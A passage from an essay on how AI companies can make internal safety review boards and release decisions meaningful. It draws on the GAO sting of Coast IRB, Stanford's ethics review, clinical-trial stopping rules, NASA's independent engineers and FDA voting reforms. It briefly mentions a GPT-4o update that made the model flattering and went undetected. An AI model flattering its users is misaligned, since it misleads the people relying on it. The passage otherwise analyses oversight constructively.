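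Coast's review would have raised its change rate, because the members asked for a revision and got it. An auditor who counted changes without reading them would have concluded that the board was doing its job.

The hearing record also shows that the doctor who reviewed the study for Coast had asked whether the FDA had really cleared the gel, but told the other members that a lack of clearance wouldn't affect his recommendation. The chair relied on him and voted in favour without reading the whole plan. Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, had told congressional staff that members usually voted within 48 hours of receiving a study. After Congress asked Coast for its documents, employees needed only a few hours to discover that the company and the licence were fake. They could have checked before the vote, but Coast's procedure didn't require it.

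### What earlier inspections had missed

Few people would have expected this from Coast's earlier record. By its own account, it had overseen thousands of trials, including some for major drug companies. FDA inspectors had visited several times and found only minor problems until 2007, when they followed up a complaint. The FDA (2008) then warned Coast's chief executive at the time for putting a study through expedited review, a fast procedure for which the study did not qualify. He had assigned the review to a man without relevant experience, and an advertisement for the study had gone through the same procedure.

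The FDA responded by barring Coast from using expedited review. This may have been the right remedy for that offence, but GAO's gel went to the full board, which approved it. An FDA official told the hearing that inspectors usually spend a few days at a board and follow two or three studies through its files. Inspectors can find out this way that a board broke its own rules, but they are less likely to find out that seven members who followed the rules would approve a dangerous study.

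### How much the test proved

Dueber argued that Coast had done what the regulations required. According to the trade publication BioWorld, he said boards had no duty to check applicants' credentials, though Coast began doing so after the test. He had a point about the licence, because none of the three boards questioned it, even though it was dated 1990 and doctors in Virginia must renew theirs every two years. All three boards failed to detect forged documents, but two recognised that the study was dangerous. An auditor has to decide in advance which of these abilities to measure.

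The gel's danger is also less certain than it seems. Dueber said that Coast's reviewer knew of a similar product that surgeons used in comparable amounts, and Kutz acknowledged that GAO didn't verify the other boards' claims about the health risk. But the application contained no evidence that the gel was safe, which was reason enough to refuse it. In a better test, several independent experts would agree beforehand that the defect should stop the project.

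Dueber also asked why GAO had tested only three boards instead of 40 or 50. The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO* quotes an estimate of about 10,000 such boards in the United States. GAO chose boards that required relatively little paperwork at first, so its sample was not random. Even in a random sample, one failure out of three would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The test shows that an established board could approve such a study, but not how many others would.

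The evidence about Coast also comes from a single file. Even a board that catches nine bad studies in ten would occasionally miss one. The emails and the chair's admission are more damaging than the vote because they describe habits that would probably have affected other studies.

### The ethics and cost of seeded cases

GAO never mixed the gel, and no patient received it. Coast still objected strongly to the test. Applied Clinical Trials' *Coast IRB Tells Congressional Committee Sting Operation Was Illegal and Harmful* reports Coast's complaint that GAO had broken Virginia law by forging the licence. GAO did set some limits. Kutz told the hearing that his team hadn't applied for federal research money, and probably wouldn't have, because a fake applicant might have taken a real one's place.

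In April 2009 the FDA sent Coast another warning letter, citing five "serious violations". Coast stopped approving new studies while it prepared a plan to correct the violations, but then decided to close, according to CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation*. Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* describes how it first had to hand its studies over to other boards. Exposing a weak board can therefore disrupt genuine work, although leaving it in charge of experiments on people could be worse.

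An AI company can test its own board with much less deception. It can tell members that some files will contain planted defects without saying which, and it doesn't need to forge official documents. Somebody outside the board should keep a list of these files and make sure that nobody acts on their approval. The company should use the results to improve the board, not to punish members who miss a defect, because punishment may lead members to refuse anything doubtful. The warning may also make members more careful than usual, which would spoil a single test but would be a benefit if the company made the tests permanent.

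The main drawback of seeding is the time it takes members, since five seeded cases among 40 real ones would make up about a ninth of their work. It is also hard to make the files believable. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could hardly mistake an invented flagship model for a real one, because its members work at the company. An auditor could instead put a false test result into a genuine file and correct it before anyone decides whether to release the model, but this might delay the launch and make members trust the next file less. Seeding is much easier with a board that sees hundreds of small products a year.

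### How people can game the measures

Once a company judges its board by these numbers, people have a reason to improve the numbers instead of the reviews. Executives who want a June launch could propose May and let the board delay it by a month. Members could request a small edit to every proposal, which would raise the change rate just as Coast's consent form did. A sales team could agree on a contract in conversation and sign it the day after the review, so that the deal appears to have followed the review.

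Seeded cases have a similar weakness. A board that objected to every file would catch every planted defect. The auditor therefore also needs to submit sound files and count how many the board wrongly rejects, since each wrong rejection can block a safe launch.

Applicants can also avoid a strict board if they can choose who reviews them. GAO showed this by setting up a fake ethics board and advertising it with the words "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a study that involved surgery. According to Stupak, a research coordinator said they had picked the board because it was cheap and quick. Staff at an AI company may be able to do something similar by describing a product so that it gets a lighter review. The auditor should therefore also check a few products that never reached the board.

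Someone who doesn't answer to the product's managers has to read a sample of complete files and judge whether the recorded changes mattered, because no formula prevents all of this.

### What Microsoft publishes

Microsoft reviews enough AI products for such an audit to work. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a programme for "sensitive uses", meaning AI that could affect people's legal status or life opportunities, seriously injure them or restrict their human rights. The programme has processed more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, including over 450 between July 2025 and June 2026. In those twelve months, employees also submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for a broader pre-release review.

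Microsoft also reports that more than 30% of the 450 cases involved AI agents or similar autonomous systems, and that nearly 30% were products made for particular customers. It doesn't report how many submissions it refused, restricted or delayed, so readers can't calculate an approval rate from these figures, let alone a change rate.

Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported in 2023 that Microsoft claimed to have declined to build and deploy specific AI applications. This suggests that the company's reviews can end in refusal, but a few refusals are a much larger share of 40 cases than of 1,900.

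One of the case studies in the 2026 report covers Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings for its user. It went through a sensitive-use review, and its developers required it to get the user's approval before sending or changing anything, unless the user had already given permission. Microsoft released it to a limited group in March 2026 and more widely in June. The review may have led to the approval step and the gradual release, or the developers may have planned both from the start. Readers can't tell which, because Microsoft doesn't describe what was planned before the review.

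Review outcomes can be published even where secrecy matters, as the surveillance court's are. A 2015 law requires annual figures on how many applications the court granted, modified and denied, and the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts has published them for every year since in its *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. The office at first blacked out one category in the 2024 report, then restored it in June 2025 after the government stopped treating it as classified. An AI company could publish a similar table without naming any products. The company would need to count proposals from their first submission and include those that staff withdrew after hearing the reviewers' concerns.

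With 450 reviews a year, Microsoft's table would also be fairly precise. If reviewers changed 5% of the decisions, the true rate would probably be between about 3% and 7.5%, a much narrower range than the imaginary auditor got from 40 reviews. OpenAI's board reviews too few major models for a useful rate. Outsiders who learn the dates of its reviews can compare them with the dates of its public promises, but they can't see the votes, objections or answers.

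## Giving a board its say before commitment, and the power to stop

A company whose board never changes anything can hold the review before anyone has made commitments, decide in advance which results will stop a launch, give people who aren't responsible for the schedule the power to stop it, or let outsiders examine its work. Most of the experience with these remedies comes from universities, medicine and spaceflight. AI companies have adopted some of the remedies more recently, and have already loosened one.

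### Review before the money arrives

Stanford University researchers who win a grant from the university's AI institute must complete an ethics review before they get the money. Stanford set up this Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in 2020 to cover harms that ordinary research ethics boards leave out. Under US federal rules, those boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying what the researchers learn.

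Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe in *ESR* the procedure they helped to design. Researchers submit a short statement with their proposal, explaining the project's risks to society and how they will address them. The institute chooses which proposals it wants to fund, based on scientific merit, and sends them to the ESR. At least two panel members read each one, and the full panel meets to discuss the most worrying. The panel then recommends some proposals immediately and asks the researchers behind the others to respond to its concerns, more than once if necessary. The institute makes the final decision.

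In its first year, the panel reviewed six large grants and 35 small ones. It asked for a response on all six large grants and ten of the small ones, and eventually recommended all 41. At least one member had wanted to veto several projects.

Some of the commitments the panel obtained were more substantial than others. A team building AI tutors promised to design them for use with a teacher in the room and to test them with diverse groups of students. Another team wanted to detect stress in people at work, and the panel worried about what employers might do with the technology. The researchers promised to explain its privacy protections in all their papers, which might influence other engineers but would not stop an employer from misusing it.

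In a survey, 58% of the researchers who replied said Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) had influenced the design of their project. The replies covered only 23 of the 35 small grants, and the paper *Ethics and Society Review* gives a margin of error from 37% to 77%. Nobody had recorded what the researchers had planned before the review, and a few had applied partly because they liked the idea of it. Of the 16 researchers interviewed, four could name a concrete change, and one of the four was considering making privacy the main subject of the research.

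Among researchers whom the panel had asked to respond, 67% reported an influence, not much higher than the overall share. Much of the effect may therefore have come from writing the statement. One engineer recalled that their team spent two hours thinking up bad uses of its technology because it didn't want to embarrass itself in front of the panel. This is direct, if anecdotal, evidence of the anticipation effect.

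Even this review came too late for one researcher, who said the panel's concerns might have changed the project if the team had not already collected its data.

By November 2024, the ESR had reviewed over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million, according to a letter from Stanford HAI (2024), the AI institute, to the US National Science Foundation. The letter reports how often particular risks came up (bias in 80% of projects, deliberate misuse in 61%) but not how many projects changed as a result, so the first-year survey remains the main measurement. The letter does describe one case in which researchers building a tool to predict whether new chemicals are toxic realised that somebody could use it to design poisons. The panel pressed them for stronger precautions, and after consulting officials and other scientists, the researchers voluntarily came back for more help.

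### What happens when review comes late

For comparison, the large AI conferences review ethics at the end of a project, when researchers submit a finished paper. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) followed up on papers that reviewers at one of these conferences, ICLR, had flagged for an ethical concern. Of the 1,857 flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn, they traced 446 to a later public version.

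| What the authors changed in response to the concern | Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 217 (49%) |
| Mainly the wording | 153 (34%) |
| The methods, the procedures or both | 76 (17%) |

Nishi and colleagues read 25 cases more closely and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. One author compared peer review to a coin flip.

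These results aren't directly comparable with Stanford's 58%, because Stanford asked researchers about their own projects, whereas Nishi and colleagues compared manuscripts. Their sample also leaves out accepted papers, whose authors may have kept their promises, and projects abandoned because of the criticism. The reviewers both arrived late and lost their influence as soon as the conference rejected the paper. An early review might do no better if nobody checked later whether the researchers had kept their promises.

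Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethical concerns when they submit a paper elsewhere. An AI company could likewise attach a board's unanswered objections to the file for the next version of a model. This would matter at OpenAI, which intends to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base as the version it shelved.

### Early review in a company

A company can't withhold a research grant from its own product team, but it controls other things the team needs. Bernstein and colleagues suggest tying the review to permission to hire staff. Computing time would probably also work, since a team can't train a large model without it. The company would release some of the computing time after an early review and the rest after a second, when there are test results.

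The early review has less evidence, and the product may change afterwards. *Looking Beyond the IRB* (Waeiss, Levi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the European Research Council deals with this by writing the promised precautions into the grant contract when a project raises complex ethical issues. Reviewing everything is also a lot of work. In Horizon 2020, a former EU research programme, every proposal in line for funding went through an ethics procedure. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* explains that applicants first filled in a checklist and outside experts then examined the proposals that needed it. Waeiss and colleagues, several of whom run the ESR, admit that such reviews slow down grants and could shrink to a "perfunctory" checklist as they grow. Product teams that fill in the same form many times will also learn which answers cause no trouble.

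### Rules written before the results

Even when the review happens earlier, people who want a launch can nearly always find a reason why a bad test result is less serious than it looks. This is harder if they agreed beforehand what would count as a bad result.

Clinical trials often have a board that reviews them while they can still be changed or stopped. The sponsor appoints a data monitoring committee, whose members are independent of the sponsor and see the results as they come in. The committee advises the sponsor whether to continue, change or stop the trial, as Morgan Lewis' *FDA Releases Guidance on Data Monitoring Committees for Clinical Trial Management* (2024) explains. The FDA requires such a committee only for emergency research in which patients can't give consent.

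The trial's protocol, written before the trial starts, may include rules for when the committee should recommend stopping. The table compares the rules in three published plans: *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery*, on bowel cancer that has spread within the abdomen; *Evaluating pharmacological THRomboprophylaxis in Individuals undergoing superficial endoVEnous treatment*, on preventing blood clots after vein treatment; and *The effect of tranexamic acid on the risk of death and hysterectomy*, on severe bleeding after childbirth.

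| Trial | When it can stop early | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancer | After 80 patients, if fewer than half of those on the new treatment complete the planned surgery, or if their rate of major complications is at least 20% higher | The steering committee, which must tell an ethics committee if it rejects the monitors' advice |
| Blood clots | Halfway, if the treatment looks useless; at any time, if it does avoidable harm | The steering committee, on the monitors' recommendation |
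| Bleeding | When the results prove benefit or harm "beyond reasonable doubt" and would change what doctors do | The monitors decide whether the steering committee sees the results |

Only the bowel cancer trial has a numerical rule for safety. The blood clot trial has a numerical rule for futility, which the committees may override, and leaves harm to their judgement. In the bleeding trial, the monitors would generally look for a difference of at least three standard errors, which chance alone would produce only about once in 370 comparisons. But according to the plan, no purely mathematical rule can define sufficient proof.

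Medicine is also less consistent about when to stop a trial than an outsider might expect. Tyson, Pedroza and colleagues (2016) complain in *Stopping guidelines for an effectiveness trial* that stopping guidelines are often vague or missing. A systematic review, *Adaptive designs in clinical trials*, found stopping boundaries in 41% of 317 studies whose designs allowed changes partway through, though some of the others may not have needed them. Under current guidance, *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, trial protocols should state the stopping guidelines, who will see the early results and who makes the final decision.

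An AI company could copy two features of these trials even if its board stays advisory. In the bowel cancer trial, the steering committee may reject the monitors' advice, but it must do so openly. In the bleeding trial, the monitors see the results before the people running the trial do. At an AI company, managers usually see the results first, which gives them time to settle on an explanation before the board meets.

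The comparison is weaker for the rules themselves. Researchers choose a few outcomes to follow at the start of a trial, while an AI system can go wrong in ways nobody wrote down. OpenAI had no test for flattery when it updated GPT-4o in 2025, so the update would have passed a numerical rule. A company needs fixed rules for the dangers it can foresee and someone with the authority to stop a launch for other reasons.

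### Thresholds that a company can rewrite

The closest thing to a stopping rule at an AI company is a capability threshold. The company promises not to go further without certain safeguards once a model can do a specified dangerous thing. These promises can have real effects, as when OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra.

But the company that makes the rule can also change it. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying it may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that the rival's system would already have raised the risk to the world, so OpenAI's safeguards could do less to reduce it. To use the clause, OpenAI must confirm that such a release has happened, judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep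 its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Anthropic went further in February 2026 by dropping the pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development of a model if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also said that one company might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards alone.

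The arguments for both changes are serious. If a rival's product will cause the same harm anyway, stopping prevents little of it, and the company still loses a launch. A weaker promise that a company means to keep is also better than a stronger one it would certainly break. However, both changes make the rule weakest during a close race, when executives are most tempted to ignore their reviewers. If every developer reserves the right to follow the least careful one, that developer sets the standard for all of them.

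OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's, because it depends on a particular event and OpenAI has to announce that it is using the clause. Anthropic's clause depends on whether Anthropic has a significant lead, which is a matter of opinion. Each company decides for itself whether its exception applies.

Companies need to revise their thresholds as they learn more about AI. But a change is suspicious if it lets through a model that has just failed. A company could avoid this suspicion by applying new rules only to models it has not yet tested, and by asking the board's opinion of the change before it takes effect.

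### NASA's independent engineers

In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. Foam had come off on earlier flights too, and managers had got used to it. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers didn't pursue the request.

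The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the same managers were responsible for the shuttle's schedule, cost and safety, and that the programmes funded the safety staff who were supposed to check them. It recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or cost. The authority would set technical requirements, be the only body that could grant exceptions to them, and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to fly. NASA gave the role first to its chief engineer and later divided it among engineering, safety and medical staff.

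The arrangement faced a hard test in June 2006, before a flight of the shuttle Discovery. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both opposed the launch because foam could still break off around some brackets on the tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued the foam endangered the shuttle but not the crew, who could inspect the damage in orbit and wait on the space station for a rescue. He also thought a delay would put more pressure on the remaining flights, which NASA had to complete by 2010. Scolese and O'Connor put their objections in writing but didn't appeal, since they agreed that the crew had a refuge. Discovery took off on 4 July and returned safely.

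The safe return doesn't show that Griffin was right, since even a flight with a one in a hundred chance of disaster would probably have gone well. His decision was still better than those made during Columbia's flight, because the objection reached the person in charge in specific terms, from people whose budgets didn't depend on the launch, and he had to explain why he disagreed. But for this launch the authority could in practice only recommend. Its members were independent of the shuttle's managers but not of the administrator, who was responsible for both safety and the schedule.

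For an AI company, this suggests asking who controls the reviewers' budget and appointments. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and also decides on releases, the kind of arrangement the Columbia investigators criticised. The Safety and Security Committee is better separated from the leadership because its members are directors of the nonprofit. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company can use a board's funding as leverage and that managers can disband an internal board. Meta reduced the funding risk by paying several years of its Oversight Board's budget, about $20 million a year, into a trust in advance.

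### Examiners from outside

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Altman quickly endorsed the idea. On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. They agreed to monitor what their systems can do and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports. The accord also provides for a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press. That committee could have the power to halt a release, as OpenAI's does, or it could only receive reports.

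The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. The eight voluntary commitments on safety and transparency that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023 give an idea of what to expect. A year later, MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024) found that the companies were testing their models for flaws more thoroughly. But Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who reviewed the companies' answers, said it wasn't clear whether they would have done so anyway.

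In October 2026, the main questions about embedded evaluators were still open: who would pay them, what they could see and whom they would report to. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes OpenAI saying it was "actively finalizing contracts" with assessors. The company had just dismissed three employees. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Balesni reported that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and evaluators will learn much less if employees avoid them.

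Evaluators also have technical limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to know whether test results hold outside the test. Anka Reuel, one of Schuett's co-authors, said that evaluations become less accurate as researchers move from single models to groups of agents. An outside evaluation may therefore give a board a more honest account of a system without making the board much more certain about how the system will behave.

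Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits, which are better suited to reviewing a company's procedures than its individual launches. In September 2026 alone, OpenAI released one major model and cancelled the release of another, so an annual auditor would see most decisions long after the company had made them.

An audit of procedure can also fail to detect a ceremonial review, because such a review can follow every rule. Waeiss and colleagues note that after decades of research ethics boards, there is still no strong evidence that complying with their rules protects participants.

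An embedded evaluator can better judge whether a review could change a decision, because they would be there before the launch. But they can tell the public only if their contract lets them publish without the company's permission. They would also need protection against losing access after an unwelcome report. Otherwise, like a board member hoping for reappointment, they would have a reason to avoid criticizing the company.

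### Should a board have a veto?

None of these remedies forces a company to stop. A binding veto would, but there are good reasons to hesitate.

A veto can cause delay even if the board never uses it, because nobody can launch until the members have met. In the worked model the review adds 23 per system, so the company would do better without it if waiting for the board lost more than that. Schuett and colleagues write that a board may be unable to decide anything if it needs too large a majority or too many members present. Where every launch needs the board's approval, a deadlock would block safe products along with dangerous ones. The board will also raise false alarms.

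It is also unclear who would hold such a board responsible. A chief executive who launches a harmful product may face lawsuits and lose their job, while outside experts who block a useful one may face no consequences. Most of the interviewed researchers who had gone through Stanford's review thought the panel should be able to reject an especially troubling project, but some raised this problem. One medical researcher questioned how much authority the panel should have unless it also took the blame when a project it had approved went wrong. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a central organisation could oversee the boards of several companies, though that organisation would also need oversight.

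A company also has a stronger reason to choose agreeable members for a board that can veto its decisions, because it can't ignore that board as it could an advisory one. The board's approval might then make the company's own preferences look independently endorsed.

Finally, people are less open with someone who can stop their work. Even at Stanford, where the panel tried to act as a coach, researchers initially listed their projects' risks but argued that those risks were unlikely. The ESR had to change its instructions to get them to propose precautions. If a board could veto a launch, teams would have more reason to leave doubts out of the file or to submit only their safest products.

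These objections are stronger against some vetoes than others. Delay and hidden files are the main problems when a board has to approve hundreds of small products, most of which the company could withdraw within days. They matter less for the few releases that could do severe or irreversible harm, where a mistaken launch would do far more harm than a few weeks' wait. Taking away a board's veto wouldn't solve the problems of capture and edited files, because advisory boards are vulnerable to both.

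Even a binding decision may not stop a company. Schuett and colleagues point out that if an external board gets its power from a contract, a company that defies it faces at worst a claim for breach of contract. The company could go ahead with a launch if it expected to earn more from it than it would have to pay for the breach.

A board can also have powers short of an absolute veto. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a company's directors could overrule the board, but only by a majority as large as the board's. A board could have the right to postpone a launch once, for a fixed period. Or the chief executive could overrule the board but have to report this to an outside body before the launch, as the steering committee in the bowel cancer trial has to tell the ethics committee. For most products, a duty to answer the board in writing is probably enough. For a model that could cause severe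 harm, an objection should stop the launch by default, and anyone who wants to overrule it should have to do so openly and under their own name.

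## Running the meeting so that evidence can change minds

Even a board with the power to stop a launch needs meetings that bring out what its members know. The chair can help by deciding when members write down their views, who speaks first and how they vote. Researchers have tested several such rules, mostly on students and on the committees that advise the FDA about new drugs.

### First judgements in private

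Before the meeting, each member can read the file alone and send the chair a written judgement that no other member sees. The chair then knows whether members disagree, which matters because divided groups seem to make better use of their information.

In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked 135 groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four applicants. One applicant had seven good points and three bad ones, while the others each had four good and six bad. Most groups faced a hidden profile, meaning the information was divided so that members couldn't tell from their own share who the best applicant was. The experimenters then asked each student for a preference and formed groups whose members agreed or disagreed.

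| Members' preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose the best applicant |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same weaker applicant | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, but nobody preferred the best applicant | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one member preferred the best applicant | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped even when every member was wrong. Divided groups talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% in groups that agreed. Members of one unanimous group compared preferences, found that they matched, and chose an applicant without mentioning a single fact about any of them.

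The difference between 7% and 26% is only just statistically significant, and the experimenters couldn't assign students entirely at random because they had to work with the students' existing preferences. Stasser and Titus found no such benefit in 1985, when 12% of the groups whose information favoured two different candidates chose the best one, compared with 24% of those whose information all favoured the same candidate. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that Stasser and Titus tried to create disagreement by giving members different information, which didn't work well.

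If all the members' first judgements agree, the chair has a reason to spend more time on the discussion. The board may be right, since many of the proposals that reach it will be sound, but asking each member for the strongest fact against the shared view takes little effort.

Writing a judgement early is also risky, because people who have stated a preference judge later evidence less impartially. The form should therefore start with questions about what worries the member most, what evidence supports that concern, and what the tests left out. It can end with a provisional vote. The chair should keep these votes private, since members who learn what their colleagues prefer may read less carefully.

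### Facts first, and the chair's opinion last

Members should go through the evidence before anyone says whether to launch. They can write each fact on a shared list, under the option it supports. *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content* tested this on hidden profiles. Participants who listed and organised all the information were more likely to identify the best and worst options. The experiment measured individual decisions, so it doesn't show that a list would change how a group talks. But a list would at least make it harder for a board to forget a fact that only one member mentioned.

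The evidence for having the most senior person speak last is indirect. People tend to move towards the known opinion of somebody they answer to, so a chair who opens by praising the product may not hear much criticism of it. However, senior people are more willing than others to mention facts nobody else knows, so the board might miss something important if the chair stays silent. A sensible compromise is for the chair to share facts early and give an opinion at the end.

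### Sincere critics and appointed ones

If nobody on the board objects, the chair can appoint a devil's advocate, a member who argues against the favoured option whatever their own view. This popular remedy may work less well than it appears to.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that compared appointed critics with sincere ones. Participants considered how much compensation to award in a case and read arguments that seemed to come from other participants, though the experimenters had written them all. On the first ballot, each participant learned that two of the others also favoured a low award. A third either agreed, sincerely wanted a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere critic and the devil's advocate used the same words. When participants then listed their thoughts about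 the case, those who had faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for their original view.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether people take a devil's advocate more seriously when they know what the advocate really believes. Some participants were told that the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, some that the advocate disagreed with it, and some were told nothing. Judged by the number and quality of solutions participants came up with, a sincere critic did better than all three versions of the devil's advocate.

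In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth's explanation is that people can't really argue with somebody who is pretending. She also says that a sincere critic can free others to disagree even if the critic is wrong, which fits the divided groups in the pilot experiment.

Other research is more favorable to devil's advocates. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two reviews which found that such techniques improve group decisions, though they suggest that the benefit may come from the structure the techniques give a meeting. The results are compatible if an appointed critic is better than none but worse than a sincere one. The experiments also measured different things. Nemeth and her co-authors looked at people's thoughts and solutions, and having more ideas doesn't always lead to a better decision.

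An AI board can use the private judgements to find the member with the most doubts and ask that person to open the case for delay. If no member has doubts, the chair could invite an outside specialist who does, and appoint a devil's advocate only if there is nobody to invite.

*Innovation Adoption by Committee* (2024) used meeting transcripts to model how FDA advisers learn from one another, and estimated that deliberation makes their decisions significantly more accurate. It also found that changing the rules of deliberation or the membership doesn't uniformly improve the results. A rule that helps one board might therefore do nothing for another, or make its decisions worse.

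### Voting at the same moment

Until the summer of 2007, the FDA's advisers voted aloud, one after another. "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question," said a member who had to vote first on the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. The FDA switched to simultaneous voting to stop early votes from influencing later ones. Members raised their hands at first and later used electronic buttons. They state their votes for the record and explain them only after everyone has voted.

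Members of FDA advisory committees sometimes voted with their colleagues against their own judgment. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, quote a member who in 2003 thought the answer to a question about a lung drug was no, but voted yes "to go along with what I have heard here so far". Members rarely admit this, so researchers have to estimate how often it happened.

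*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) analysed 10,466 votes on 813 questions between 1996 and 2014. Under the old rule, members voted one after another, and 48% of the questions ended in a unanimous vote. Under the new rule, they voted simultaneously, and 29% did. The fall alone doesn't prove that members had been copying one another, because the later questions may have been harder. Newham and Midjord therefore built a statistical model of how members would have voted on their own assessment. It used the order in which members had voted under the old rule, and the simultaneous votes showed how they behaved when they had nobody to follow.

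Newham and Midjord estimate that about half the members were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and about 9% of votes actually changed for this reason. Temporary members were more easily swayed than regular ones (55% compared with 38%). If an AI board brings in an outside specialist for a single review, that specialist may be the person most likely to follow the others.

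*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* studied the same reform, using transcripts of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016, and offers a different explanation. Members who can't watch their colleagues vote have more reason to find out beforehand what those colleagues know. A computer analysis of the words people used found that discussions covered a wider range of subjects after the change. Members also put more of their questions to one another, and the quieter ones spoke relatively more. The wider discussion accounted for about half of the fall in unanimity, and the rest was too small to distinguish from chance.

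Both explanations could be true. Newham and Midjord's model leaves out what members learn from discussion, so some of what it measures as copying may be the effect of that learning. And a result that could be due to chance doesn't rule out copying.

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* also compared what later happened to the drugs. The safety rows cover drugs that the committees recommended and the FDA approved. The last row leaves out drugs that already had a boxed warning when they went on sale.

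| | Voting in turn | Voting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a unanimous vote | 45% | 26% |
| Drugs that committees recommended | 78 of 116 (67%) | 155 of 215 (72%) |
| Later withdrawn over safety or effectiveness | 6 of 70 (9%) | 5 of 145 (3%) |
| Later given a boxed warning | 14 of 43 (33%) | 6 of 68 (9%) |

The committees recommended at least as large a share of the drugs as before, so they didn't achieve this by becoming stricter. The evidence is unusually good because it links a rule about meetings to real harm. But every committee changed its rule on the same day, so there was no comparison group, and the FDA was tightening its limits on conflicts of interest during the same period. The newer drugs also had less time to cause problems. When the analysis allowed for that, the difference in boxed warnings remained, but the difference in withdrawals was no longer statistically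 significant.

*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* looked at an FDA panel on heart and circulation devices between 1997 and 2005. Members whose seats meant that they spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, even when the panel voted simultaneously. Simple copying should have kept them with the majority. However, the analysis left out unanimous votes, where later speakers may all have copied earlier ones. The result does suggest that speaking order can matter even if everyone votes at once, so a chair could change the order from one topic to the next.

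### Voting on exactly the same question

The reform also separated votes from comments. In February 2005, advisers voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx, which its maker had withdrawn, could return to the market. But Urfalino and Costa found that four of the 17 had attached conditions, such as a lower dose or use only in children, and so had in effect approved a different proposal. Without their votes, the result would have been 13 in favour and 15 against.

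An AI board could easily make the same mistake. If two members vote "yes" and two vote "yes, but only for adults", a secretary might record four votes for launching to everyone. The board should vote separately on the launch as planned, a restricted launch and a delay, using wording that members have seen in advance.

These final votes should be private as well as simultaneous, so that the chair can compare them with the provisional ones.

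### Written reasons and minority opinions

After voting, members should write down their reasons, and those who lost the vote should be able to add a minority opinion. Urfalino and Costa found that FDA advisers often gave no reason, or mentioned a single point without saying why it outweighed the others. Asking members what finding would have changed their vote would be more useful. If an engineer says she would have opposed the launch had the monitoring software failed one more time, the company has something to check after release.

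A company may be less likely to follow its board's advice when some members dissent. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* reports that the FDA follows 97.4% of unanimous recommendations but 81.8% of those that only a majority supports. Unanimous cases are probably easier, so disagreement may not be why the FDA follows split recommendations less often. Still, members who want the company to listen have a reason to hide their differences, which the chief executive needs to know about to judge how uncertain the advice is.

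### What publicity does to a meeting

The US Federal Reserve provides the best evidence on what happens when committee members learn that outsiders will read their words. Its Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates. Staff recorded the meetings to help them write the minutes, and most members believed the tapes were then erased. In 1993 members learned that transcripts existed, and the committee agreed to publish them with a five-year delay.

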